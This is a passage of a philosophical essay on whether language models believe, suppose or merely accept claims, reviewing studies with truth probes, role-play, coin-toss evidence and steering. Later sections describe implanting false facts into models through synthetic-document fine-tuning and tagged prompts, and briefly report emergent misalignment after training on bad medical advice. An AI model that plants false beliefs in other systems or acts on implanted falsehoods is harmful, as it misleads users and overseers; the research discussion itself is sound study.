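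A premise that the text labels incorrect is a more revealing case. Suppose a probe gives "The ice is thick" a reading of 0.50 on its own, and 0.70 after a line that labels "A truck drove across the lake" correct. The label is then changed to incorrect. If the reading follows what the text states, it should fall to 0.50 or lower. If it follows the model's own estimate of whether a truck drove across, it should stay at 0.70.

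Schouten and colleagues score a reading by dividing its distance from each pattern by the premise's original effect, which is 0.20 here. A reading of 0.55 would be 0.05 from the first pattern, for a score of 0.25, and 0.15 from the second, for a score of 0.75. No reading can score zero on both, because the two patterns have different values.

On the science questions, the mass-mean probe scored 0.20 against the first pattern and 1.28 against the second, so its readings mostly followed the text, even though Llama 2 had presumably learned in training that New York is in the northern hemisphere. Instruction tuning shifted the later layers of OLMo further toward following the text.

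On the pictures, the scores were 0.96 and 0.67. It seems more likely that the readings rose whenever the two lines were about similar things than that they followed the model's own estimate of the premise. The scores would suggest the second explanation, but a model that cannot see the picture has no such estimate. The average reading for a supported claim was also almost the same after a description that the text called correct (0.60) as after one that it called incorrect (0.61).

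Irrelevant text also moves the probes' readings. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or with premises about something else, the reading on the science questions still moved by 0.68 and 0.79 of the original effect. On the pictures, it moved by 0.99 and 1.10, about as much as with relevant premises. Probes trained on texts with premises did better, but their readings still moved by half to three quarters of the original effect. Even in the weak sense of regulation, it is hard to say that a state responds to evidence if irrelevant text influences it nearly as much.

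Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of the premises in the larger Llama 2 model towards "false". This lowered the readings for hypotheses that the premises supported, by at most ten percentage points. So a premise's position along the truth direction helps determine the position of what follows from it, as one would expect if the model used the premise to infer the hypothesis. Both suppositions and beliefs can play this role in inference.

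### "Suppose London is the capital of France"

None of those texts contains the word "suppose". Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared suppositions with other ways of presenting a false claim to a model. They chose a false alternative to each of 3,462 facts and expressed each alternative in 19 ways. The false claim that London is the capital of France might appear as a plain assertion, a supposition ("Suppose London is the capital of France"), a report of someone's belief or a remark in baby talk.

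After each sentence, they asked the model whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They counted the model as following the sentence only if it answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Asking both questions kept a general tendency to answer "no" from distorting the results. They excluded any fact the model got wrong without the sentence. This left usable results for 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

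Du and colleagues ranked ways of phrasing a false claim by how well they got the model to follow it. Across the 16 models, suppositions ranked significantly above chance, as did orders to remember the claim, appeals to authority, formal wording, emotional appeals and baby talk. Counterfactuals, belief reports, questions and hedged claims ranked significantly below chance. Plain assertion was in neither group.

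If somebody says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, it is natural to take the question as part of the supposition and answer yes. A person who gave that answer would not have changed her mind about France, so the same answer from a model does not show that models are more easily persuaded by a supposition than by an assertion. To test whether a model discharges the supposition, an experimenter would have to end it first, perhaps by adding "That was only for the sake of argument", and then ask about the real capital.

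The counterfactuals are not direct counterparts of the suppositions, either. Du and colleagues used sentences such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." This mentions London only as a consequence of something false and doesn't ask the reader to suppose that London is the capital, so a careful reader still answers "Paris". The low ranking is therefore some evidence of containment, since the models tended not to treat the consequence as true outside the conditional. The same goes for "My brother believes the capital of France is London", which should change only what a reader thinks about the brother.

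The benchmark also shows that models respond to things that are not evidence. The models reasonably gave more weight to an atlas than to a hedged remark, but they also responded to baby talk, which is no more reliable than ordinary speech.

### Judging other speakers

The same words can also be an assertion on one occasion and something else on another. In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues used Moore's paradox to test whether models take this into account (*Assertion and Belief*). Twelve models judged whether it made sense for someone to say things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones but more often than contradictions, as people do.

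Zheng and colleagues then changed the setting so that a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. She is no longer vouching for the sentence she reads, so the paradox disappears. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For a coherent sentence, it rose by 6 and 15 points respectively.

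Most of the models therefore distinguish asserting from reading aloud, but this is a judgement about Robin's state of mind and not evidence about the model's own. A model could make that judgement whatever it believed about the sentence Robin spoke. The models may also have succeeded because they had learned from philosophy books. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of the reasoning they produced before answering.

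### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied activations as the frame changed. They worked mainly with the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion weights. For general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, they recorded the activation at the word "Yes" and at the word "No", as though the model had given each answer. They then trained a probe to tell the factual answers from the others.

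They summarise the results with a margin, which is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over all questions. A positive margin means the probe scores the right answers higher overall, and a negative margin means its readings have inverted.

In the simplest experiment, a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example exchanges follow, including one where the model's scripted reply is that the earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After these exchanges, the probe's readings for new science questions were inverted, and the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 per cent to 11.8 per cent.

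It is implausible that Gemma had changed its belief about the sun. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer that was appropriate in the conversation, which matched the true answer when there was no opposite-day script. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the same questions with and without the script, labelling the answers by the facts in both cases. They used this probe for the rest of their experiments.

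The second probe did no better in longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a user talks with a model about whether it is conscious. In another, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations to Gemma as though it had produced them, which it had not, and then tested two kinds of question. The readings stayed roughly the same on general science questions, and accuracy was 95.0 per cent after both conversations. But the readings inverted on questions about the topic of the conversation. Accuracy fell from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent on questions about the model's consciousness, and from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras.

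### Poor probe, persuasion or framing

One explanation is that the second probe is still a poor one. Training on opposite day teaches a probe to ignore one kind of game, but this may not carry over to others. The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues did even worse, often falling below chance on general science too after a long conversation. But the supervised probe still worked on general science in the same conversations where it failed on chakras. If the long text had disrupted the probe, it should have done worse on both kinds of question.

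*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) proposes a way to check whether a probe tracks the facts during role-play. It defines a model's default belief as the position the model consistently takes as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To find it, the researchers sample five answers to each question and keep only the questions on which the answers match the facts. They then give the model a character who holds the opposite view and test whether probes still detect the default belief. The definition is useful, but it describes what a model does when nobody asks it to play a part, and a model that accepted a claim as a policy without believing it could be just as consistent.

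Another explanation, that the conversation persuaded the model, does not fit two of Lampinen and colleagues' results well, although repetition and flattery do persuade people. When they replayed a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. They also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user says that this has been an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the readings a good way back towards the facts, though the user had offered no evidence about chakras.

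They conclude that the model's readings adapt to the role it is playing, without its "beliefs" changing in any deeper sense. This seems to me the best of the three explanations, but the argument script doesn't quite establish it. Each speech adds new arguments for the side the model is playing, so the readings of a listener who agreed with whoever spoke last would swing in the same way. One could separate role-playing from agreement with the last speaker by having the model read the debate as a bystander and checking whether the swings persist.

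The late correction is relevant to discharge because, if the model had only been playing a believer in chakras, ending the role should have restored the readings completely. But the margin on chakras did not become positive again, and the margin on general science got worse, although accuracy there remained at 94.8 per cent. Either the criticism did not fully end the role, or the model kept some of what it had accepted while playing it.

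Stories had much less effect. In these tests, the user asks for a story, the model's reply contains one, and the user then asks questions. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious, but still far less than in the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that stories have less effect because they make the pretence explicit.

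That may be so, but the stories also differ from the conversations in being over. Once the model has finished a story, a question about the sun is naturally about the real sun, whereas nothing in the chakra conversation indicates that the role has ended. Lampinen and colleagues took no readings in the middle of a story, so we do not know whether "There are cities inside the sun" ever had a high reading. If it did, the result is an example of discharge. Otherwise, there was nothing to discharge, and the result shows only that fiction does not change these readings.

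The 12-billion-weight Gemma showed similar but weaker inversions, and the 4-billion-weight model showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether size itself mattered or whether the smallest model made less use of the conversation.

### Playing Darwin

Explicit role-play ought to be more like a story than a conversation that has drifted. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B with fifteen historical characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and a generic Victorian spiritualist.

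For each character, the experiment compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have recognised as false. If role-play affects only what a model outputs, the truth readings of both kinds should change by the same amount.

They brought the characters about in four ways:

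- A prompt describes the character's identity, period, manner and knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers give details of the character's life without the name.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights, uses 300 answers in the character's voice.
- A longer procedure called Open Character Training starts from a short account of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the account, and then trains it on descriptions of itself in the character's voice.

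When asked for its name, birthplace and so on, Llama answered in character 100 per cent of the time with the prompt, 98.4 per cent after fine-tuning, and 50.4 per cent with 32 biographical details.

The truth readings changed much less. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the score of the characters' mistaken beliefs in Llama by 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. True statements that the characters would also have accepted scored 0.86. The mistaken beliefs presumably scored well above 0 before fine-tuning because many old books state them as facts.

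The characters' beliefs still had some effect on the scores. Prompting lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement, including plain truths, but it lowered those of the characters' own mistakes by only 0.91, compared with 1.88 for falsehoods the characters would have rejected. After fine-tuning, the drops were 0.07 and 1.67. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between the two drops "protection". It matters more than the drops themselves because a chat format shifts all the scores.

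In Llama, some of the protection depends little on the particular character. The gap was 0.88 when Sturgeon and colleagues used the right biographical details, 0.67 when they used details from other characters' lives, and 0.33 when they used encyclopedia facts about other subjects. In Qwen, only the right details gave a positive gap.

This is close to what we would expect if the probe detected something like belief and role-play left that belief unchanged. The model answers as Darwin would, but the probe's score for the aether stays on the false side of the scale. This contrasts with the inversions that Lampinen and colleagues found. One reason may be that "You are Charles Darwin" makes the pretence explicit and the chakra conversation does not. Another may be that the chakra conversation is full of claims about chakras, whereas the Darwin prompt need not mention the aether. Probing the model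 after a long conversation in which "Darwin" defends the aether would help to decide between these explanations.

### Standing by a claim

Sturgeon and colleagues compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model malicious on many other subjects. They trained models on bad medical advice, after which the Llama model gave misaligned answers to 6 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original. Its readings for false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible rose by 0.28.

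They also tested behaviour, using a method other researchers had developed for facts implanted by training. They presented a false claim as something the model had said, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

| Training | Rise in truth reading | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
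|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two concern mistakes that the characters would have shared, and the figure of 0.12 is the rise for those mistakes relative to falsehoods the characters would have rejected. In the last row, the rise concerns atrocities, but the behavioural results cover thirteen kinds of false statement.

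Sturgeon and colleagues read the table as ranking kinds of fine-tuning by how deeply they change the model. In their view, fine-tuning on a character's answers gives the model a role it already had available, whereas training on bad medical advice changes its view of the world. The medical training also altered the truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58, compared with 0.97 after fine-tuning on a character, where 1 would mean the directions were the same. The effect on atrocity denial remained when they used the original probe, with a rise of 0.48, compared with 0.29 for the new probe.

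Standing by a claim is harder to treat as a sign of belief, because the models that had learned from bad medical advice had become more likely to stand by their claims in general. They also stood by harmless falsehoods at high rates, including false statements about capital cities, although their truth readings for such statements had barely moved. Within the fine-tuned characters, truth readings and standing by a claim did agree to some extent. The models stood by about 7 per cent of the mistakes whose truth reading was one standard deviation below average and about 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above it.

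Reasoning from the claim is not a clean test of containment either. The character's prompt was still in place when the model answered the second question, so the frame had not ended. A model playing Darwin well should reason from the aether when asked about light. If the fine-tuned model did so only a third of the time, it may have been playing the role badly rather than containing the claim. To test containment, the experimenter would have to ask about light in a part of the task that the role does not cover, such as a calculation the user needs for a real lamp. Removing the prompt halfway through the conversation would test discharge.

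Open Character Training went further than role-play in one respect. Llama's probe readings rose for the characters' mistakes and fell for modern truths that the characters would have denied, as one would expect if the model's whole outlook had changed. But the lower readings appeared only with a probe that Sturgeon and colleagues had retrained on the altered model, not with the original probe. The altered model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama.

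The challenge "Many experts disagree" is a weak test of revision because it is the same whatever the claim and gives no reason to doubt any particular one. A state regulated for truth need not change in response to it, though it should change when given good evidence. The original models maintained true claims more often than false ones, so they were not simply giving in to pressure. But to test whether the model's Darwin could be persuaded that there is no aether, an experimenter would have to describe the experiments that failed to detect it, and compare the effect with that of an equally long speech containing no evidence.

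## Whether new evidence revises what a model holds true

To test whether a model playing Darwin could give up the aether, an experimenter would need evidence of known strength, so that she could calculate how far it should move a rational listener. Coin tosses provide such evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models information about a coin, added new tosses, and measured how far the models' predictions moved. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and have between 8 and 397 billion weights.

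### Content and weight

Imagine an ideal observer who starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability she gives to heads on the next toss is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

If she has seen one head in two tosses, this comes to 2/4, and if she has seen twenty in forty, it comes to 21/42, both of which equal 0.5. One more head raises the first figure to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the *content* of a belief, and the number of new tosses that would count as much as the prediction its *weight*. Two beliefs can have the same content but different weights, and the difference appears only when new evidence arrives.

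To measure the weight, they tell a model that some share of past tosses landed heads (π), add m new tosses with a different share of heads (κ), and fit the model's new predictions with a formula:

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a measures how much the prediction still depends on the old information, S measures how much it depends on the new tosses, and c is a constant. The weight is

w = m·a/S

Suppose the ideal observer has a record of 64 tosses and then sees 16 more. The denominator in her prediction is 64 + 16 + 2 = 82, so a is 64/82, or about 0.78, and S is 16/82, or about 0.20. The weight is 16 × 64/16 = 64, the length of her record. The weight is also 64 if she learns only that 48 of the 64 tosses landed heads, because their order carries no information about the coin.

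Now suppose that someone asks her to assume that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Given that assumption, the tosses are independent, so the next one has a 0.75 probability of landing heads even after a long run of tails. S is 0 and no number of tosses would change her prediction, so the assumption has infinite weight. The walker's supposition about the ice also had infinite weight, since nothing the fisherman told her could lower its probability below 1.

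The weight quantifies how strongly evidence must influence a belief, which weak regulation leaves vague. The measure also works for badly calibrated models. If a model pulls all its predictions towards 0.5, a and S shrink in the same proportion and their ratio does not change.

### What a record of tosses is worth

Li and colleagues asked the models how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses (the expected-count question) and how probable it is that the next toss lands heads (the next-toss question). An ideal observer would give the same figure for both.

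She would also revise her prediction by the same amount whether she had read the tosses one by one or only their totals. To test whether models do this, Li and colleagues took cases in which a model's next-toss answers after a record and after a summary of 64 tosses agreed to within two percentage points, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the answer moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Only Qwen3-32B's answer moved equally far in both cases, and by the right amount. But when the question was about the expected count, the same model gave the record a weight of 24 and the summary a weight of 128.

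Across the nine models, 64 tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The larger models were no closer to 64 than the smaller ones. In the three smallest models, the weight of a summary hardly depended on the number of tosses it reported. When that number rose from 8 to 64, the weight under the expected-count question should have grown eightfold, but it changed by a factor of 0.7 to 3.5.

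The layout of the text mattered too. Li and colleagues also measured the probability a model gave to heads as the next word after a record of 64 tosses. For an ideal observer, S would be 0.20. In the three models they could test, S was between 0.36 and 0.76 when the sixteen new tosses were on their own line, and between 0 and 0.18 when they continued the line of the old record. In a separate test, the three smallest models read a hundred flips written out in prose, and their predictions depended much more on the last fifty than on the first fifty. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had similarly needed to discount older tosses to fit the predictions of every model they studied.

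These predictions all respond to evidence, so they are weakly regulated for truth. But they also respond to layout, such as a line break, which is not evidence about a coin. Wishes and absorbing stories also influence human beliefs without being evidence for them, so the models' sensitivity to layout doesn't by itself show that they lack beliefs. An experimenter who finds a change after counter-evidence still has to check that the position of the text did not cause it.

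### Reported rates and assumed rates

Models can also learn about a coin from testimony. A source reports a probability of heads, such as 0.75, and the text gives the source's past accuracy as either 95 or 55 per cent. Li and colleagues compare the models with an observer who thinks that the source is either right or knows nothing. If the source's past accuracy is 95 per cent, she starts by predicting heads with probability 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.74. If only 4 of 16 tosses then land heads, by Bayes's theorem her probability that the source is right falls from 0.95 to about 0.01. Her prediction falls to about 0.28, almost exactly what she would have predicted from the tosses alone. If 12 of the 16 had landed heads, she would have become nearly certain that the source was right.

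Li and colleagues gave the models instructions of three strengths: to assume that the coin has a certain probability of heads, to assume that this probability is known to be exact, or to treat it as exact whatever the observations. The first is close to an ordinary request to suppose something.

The table gives the weight, in tosses, of a reported rate and of an instructed rate in the six models that they ran themselves. "Never" means that the new tosses had no detectable effect or that the weight was more than a thousand tosses.

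| Model | Reported rate, expected-count question | Reported rate, next-toss question | Instruction, expected-count question | Instruction, next-toss question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | never | 54 | never | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 288 | 10 | never | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 205 | 23 | never | never |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 5.5 | never | never |
| Gemma-3-27B | 95 | 6.0 | never | 433 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 4.2 | never | 163 |

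Five of the six models revised a reported rate in answer to both questions, as one would expect if they treated it as testimony. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise it under the expected-count question, but this is weak evidence about how it treats sources. Even when the text contained no information about the coin, its answers to this question changed as slowly as if it had already seen 887 tosses.

No model revised an instructed rate under the expected-count question. A supposition should produce this pattern, so by this measure the models distinguish an assumption from a report. Under the next-toss question, however, four models revised the instructed rate as well. A weight of 48 means that a model that assumes a probability of 0.75 and then reads 16 tosses with 4 heads lowers its answer to about 0.63.

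That figure is hard to interpret. Someone still supposing that the probability is 0.75 would answer 0.75. Someone who took the question to be about the real coin would answer 0.28, because an assumption is not evidence about a coin. The figure may average answers of both kinds. Li and colleagues found such a mixture elsewhere, when the largest models answered the expected-count question about a summary. In two of these models, 36 and 74 per cent of the answers repeated the share of heads from the summary unchanged, while most of the other answers took the new tosses into account in some way.

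The weights in the table combine three strengths of instruction, and the differences between them may also matter. If somebody tells you that a coin is known to land heads exactly 75 per cent of the time, you may reasonably doubt the claim after twelve tails in sixteen tosses. If you are only assuming 0.75, you can go on assuming it for as long as you like. To find out how models treat a supposition, one would need the weight for the first wording alone.

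Results from larger and proprietary models favour the view that models can hold an assumption fixed. Li and colleagues found that the instructed rate did not change under either question in the two very large models they tested with instructions, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3-235B, or in the three proprietary models they tested, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. The proprietary models gave a reported rate a weight of only 0.7 to 2.1 tosses, so they treated a report very differently from an assumption.

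The experiment tests revision but not discharge, because nobody told the models that the assumption was over and then asked about the coin again. An ideal observer would then answer 0.28, because she would have learned from the tosses even while assuming something else. If a model still answered 0.75, it would have either mistaken the assumption for a fact or ignored the tosses.

### Beliefs without evidence behind them

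A researcher can also change a model's prediction without giving it evidence, by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. Li and colleagues subtracted the average activations for records with 25 per cent heads from those for records with 75 per cent heads, and added the difference once, at the end of a record of sixteen tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this changed the prediction by roughly as much as a real difference between records would have, and in one configuration by one and a half times as much.

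Li and colleagues then added sixteen new tosses. The difference between two real records kept 42 or 43 per cent of its effect on the prediction, compared with 53 per cent for an ideal observer. The steered difference kept at most 12 per cent in Llama and 24 per cent in Qwen3-8B. To check that the new tosses caused the drop, they replaced them with a passage of the same length about a town library, and the steered difference kept its full effect.

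In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered difference kept 40 per cent of its effect when Li and colleagues steered sixteen positions, while the difference produced by real records kept 29 per cent. This may be because most of the model's layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at earlier words, but they could steer only one model of this kind. When they kept adding the numbers at every position, steering shifted the predictions by an amount that the tosses did not remove.

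So a steered model may give the same answer as a model that has seen evidence, yet give it up far too easily, or not at all. Marks and Tegmark changed their models' outputs by shifting activations along a truth direction, but to find out whether the shift also produced a state that evidence regulates, one would have to present evidence afterwards and see how much of the effect remained.

Li and colleagues could not write the weight into the activations in the same way. They took the average difference in activations between records of 64 tosses and records of 8, and added it to those of a short record. In Llama-3.1-8B the short record still had a weight of only 3 to 5 tosses, against 17 for a long one. They suggest that these models keep no running count of the evidence, but work out the answer afresh from the text each time, and that the weight is whatever this rereading recovers. To test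 this, they prevented Llama from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses when it made its prediction. The content fell to 34 per cent of its former value and the weight to 29 per cent, even though the model had processed the remaining tosses with access to the first 48. They acknowledge that this does not rule out a separate store of weight.

If they are right, a model in a conversation resembles a person who rereads her notes before each answer. This doesn't count against calling her conclusions beliefs, since a conclusion reworked from all the evidence can still follow that evidence. But it makes suppositions harder to discharge, because her notes also contain whatever she once supposed, and she has to recognise each time that the supposition is over.

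### Writing the counts down

Most of these irregularities disappeared when three of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, reasoned in writing before they answered. Without reasoning, they gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 17 to 30 and a summary a weight of 16 to 107. With reasoning, they gave both a weight of 58 to 67. In 94 to 99 per cent of the written traces, the models added the old and new counts and calculated a single proportion.

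The answers depended on the written count, even when it was wrong. In one trace, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41 per cent, where the correct count would have given 42. Qwen3.8-27B made 183 miscounts that implied a different answer from the correct count, and its answer followed the miscount in 179 of them. Counting was also slow, with the three models' median output ranging from 1,926 to 11,149 tokens for a record of 64 tosses.

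When the models reasoned, they did not turn a reported rate into a count, since there was nothing to count, and they applied different rules to it. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. By contrast, all 500 reasoned answers to an instruction gave the instructed probability, as one would expect of someone who keeps a supposition fixed while reasoning.

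This is the best evidence so far that language models can revise a prediction in proportion to the evidence. But the coin doesn't exist, so the experiment, like the one with hidden Markov models, shows only how a model handles evidence within an exercise.

### One degree of belief, or several

The experiment also raises the question of what evidence revises. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses strongly affected the probability of heads as the next word but had almost no effect on the expected count the model gave. A reported rate strongly affected the expected count but had almost no effect on the probability. If a person bet on one figure and reported another, we would hesitate to call either her degree of belief.

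According to Li and colleagues, Smolin and Wilder (2026) find in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that a single hidden degree of belief predicts the outputs of strong models. Li and colleagues add that their own smaller models have at best one such degree for each way of reading them. The different readings agreed more closely in the larger models. For example, a record of 64 tosses shifted Qwen3.8-27B's estimates almost as much as it should have.

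If a model had a single degree of belief in a claim, the criterion would be much easier to apply, because an experimenter could measure it one way and expect other measurements to agree. But that would not settle whether the state is a belief, since a person's opinions within a supposition can be just as unified.

### Facts implanted by training

The models in the coin experiments received their evidence in a prompt, but researchers can also give a model new information by fine-tuning it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B and examined how deeply the model believed them. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer had rejected a move to another tour, and others were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

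Slocum and colleagues' most successful method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts from a description of a world in which the claim is true. Another model writes 40,000 documents that fit the description, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then train Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compare this method with a persuasive system prompt and with a technique that edits particular associations in the weights.

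Evidence has to form a belief as well as revise it, and in one respect the documents used to implant claims did influence the model as evidence would. The less probable a claim seemed to the original model, the harder it was to implant, as one would expect if the model's earlier training counted as evidence against it. But when Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the documents' effect weakened only for egregious claims. Adding a list of the false parts made little difference for plausible claims, though the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked about them directly. Making the people and institutions in the documents more or less credible had no strong effect either.

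Marsh and Fazio's readers also took in false claims despite a warning. If they formed beliefs, it would be unfair to deny that the model formed beliefs just because it did the same. But the readers' warning was general, whereas some notices in the model's training documents were specific.

A different instruction did prevent the belief from forming. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that opened with a prompt saying that a set of claims was false but that the model had to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer answered in line with the claims. This looks like discharge, since whatever acceptance the training produced ended with the pretence. They conjecture that the training changed only the part of the model that deals with role-play. This fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model on a character's answers leaves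 its truth readings nearly unchanged.

### Does resistance show belief?

Slocum and colleagues measure the depth of a belief by how far it generalises, how robust it is, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. A claim generalises if the model uses it in tasks that do not mention it. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and a model that had learned it should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven. The fine-tuned model and the prompted model did well on these tests, but editing the weights mostly failed. The fine-tuned and prompted models did worse with egregious claims.

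To test robustness, they told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave the claim up. The fine-tuned model usually kept it, except when the claim was egregious, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. More reasoning did not help either, as a version of Qwen3-32B with implanted claims changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

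Slocum and colleagues treat robustness as a sign of real belief. This is partly right, because a person does not abandon what she knows as soon as someone challenges it. But on Velleman's view, a belief should also respond to good reasons. Slocum and colleagues report that some of the second model's arguments were good, and a model that keeps its claim against good arguments is more like Sheryl, who could no longer revise her opinion about the farmer's market.

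The fine-tuned model may be right not to abandon the claim because of a single opponent, since 40,000 documents support it. In that case, the debate shows only that the claim has a large weight. To distinguish a heavily supported belief from one that nothing can change, an experimenter would have to vary the strength of the arguments, as Li and colleagues varied the tosses. If an implanted claim weakened more after a published measurement of baking temperatures than after a confident denial, the model would be responding to the quality of the evidence.

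Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on general knowledge and then applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classed the false version as true and the true version as false, in both the prompted and the fine-tuned model. But the prompted model gave up its claims under pressure, so a probe reading of "true" does not show that a claim will survive questioning.

A stricter test produced different results. In a smaller Llama model implanted with 20 false and 20 true facts, the researchers looked for any direction that separated the false facts from the true ones, including facts not used to find it. Such a probe identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. Some of the probe's components respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent implanted claims somewhat as it represents hypotheses. That would be a trace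 of supposition in the weights, but the probe may instead have picked up a difference in style, since the synthetic documents contain more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### Believing a fact in the prompt

The fine-tuning method needs a new training run for each set of false claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training a single model to accept any claim that appears between two tags in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims, each with hundreds of documents that treat it as true, and trained Qwen3-8B to follow a tagged claim with a document about it. Then they tested the model on claims that were not in the training data.

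Their measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that rely on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model also often relied on tagged claims, but it almost always attributed them to the prompt.

It is unclear whether this measures belief. People often say where they learned something, and a woman who tells her friend that, according to the newspaper, the bridge is closed normally believes that it is. But people who are only supposing something also tend to say so, with phrases like "on that assumption". A model that mentions the prompt in its answer could therefore be doing either. Another round of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag, raised the belief rate further, but Sutradhar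 and Roger acknowledge that it also trained the model on what they were measuring.

In the push-back test, a user asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative sources contradict it. The model trained on tagged claims held its position more often than the original model, but less often than a model fine-tuned only on the claim in question. It fell short of the single-claim models especially when the claim was egregious or concerned an event after the model's training data ended.

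Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally marked a tagged claim as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activations into the words those activations make more likely in the output. While the model wrote its answer, they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens. These words appeared strongly when the original model read a false claim, but when the trained model read the same claim in the tags, they appeared about as weakly as for a true claim.

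This does not show that the trained model believes the claim. A low count also fits supposition, since someone absorbed in working out how long it would take to cross the ice need not keep thinking that the ice is too thin. More importantly, the count depends on the tags. The same false claims produced a higher count when they appeared elsewhere in the system prompt. The model has learned to accept whatever appears inside the tags, whether or not there is any reason to think it true, which is closer to supposing than to believing.

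### An experiment that would test the criterion

None of these studies compares truth-probe readings from before and after counter-evidence, both for a claim that the model has accepted as an assertion and for the same claim when it is only a supposition. Li and colleagues measure in detail how evidence changes a model's predictions, but not how it changes truth-probe readings. Slocum and colleagues use truth probes, but they judge the effect of the debates by the model's answers.

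The experiment could use the frozen lake. In one conversation, a user reports that the ice on a lake is a foot thick and that she drilled through it that morning. In another, the user asks the model to suppose that the ice is a foot thick. The experimenter records the probe's reading for "The ice will hold" before and after adding the fisherman's report about the dog. In a control conversation, a passage of the same length about a library replaces the report. The control is needed because Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text moved their probes nearly as much as relevant text.

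If the probe measures something like belief, its reading should fall after the fisherman's report in the first conversation. In the second, the supposition should not raise the reading, which should depend only on what the model has learned about the ice. If the probe measures acceptance, the supposition should raise the reading and the fisherman's report should not change it. The experimenter would then end the supposition and take one more reading, which should reflect the report.

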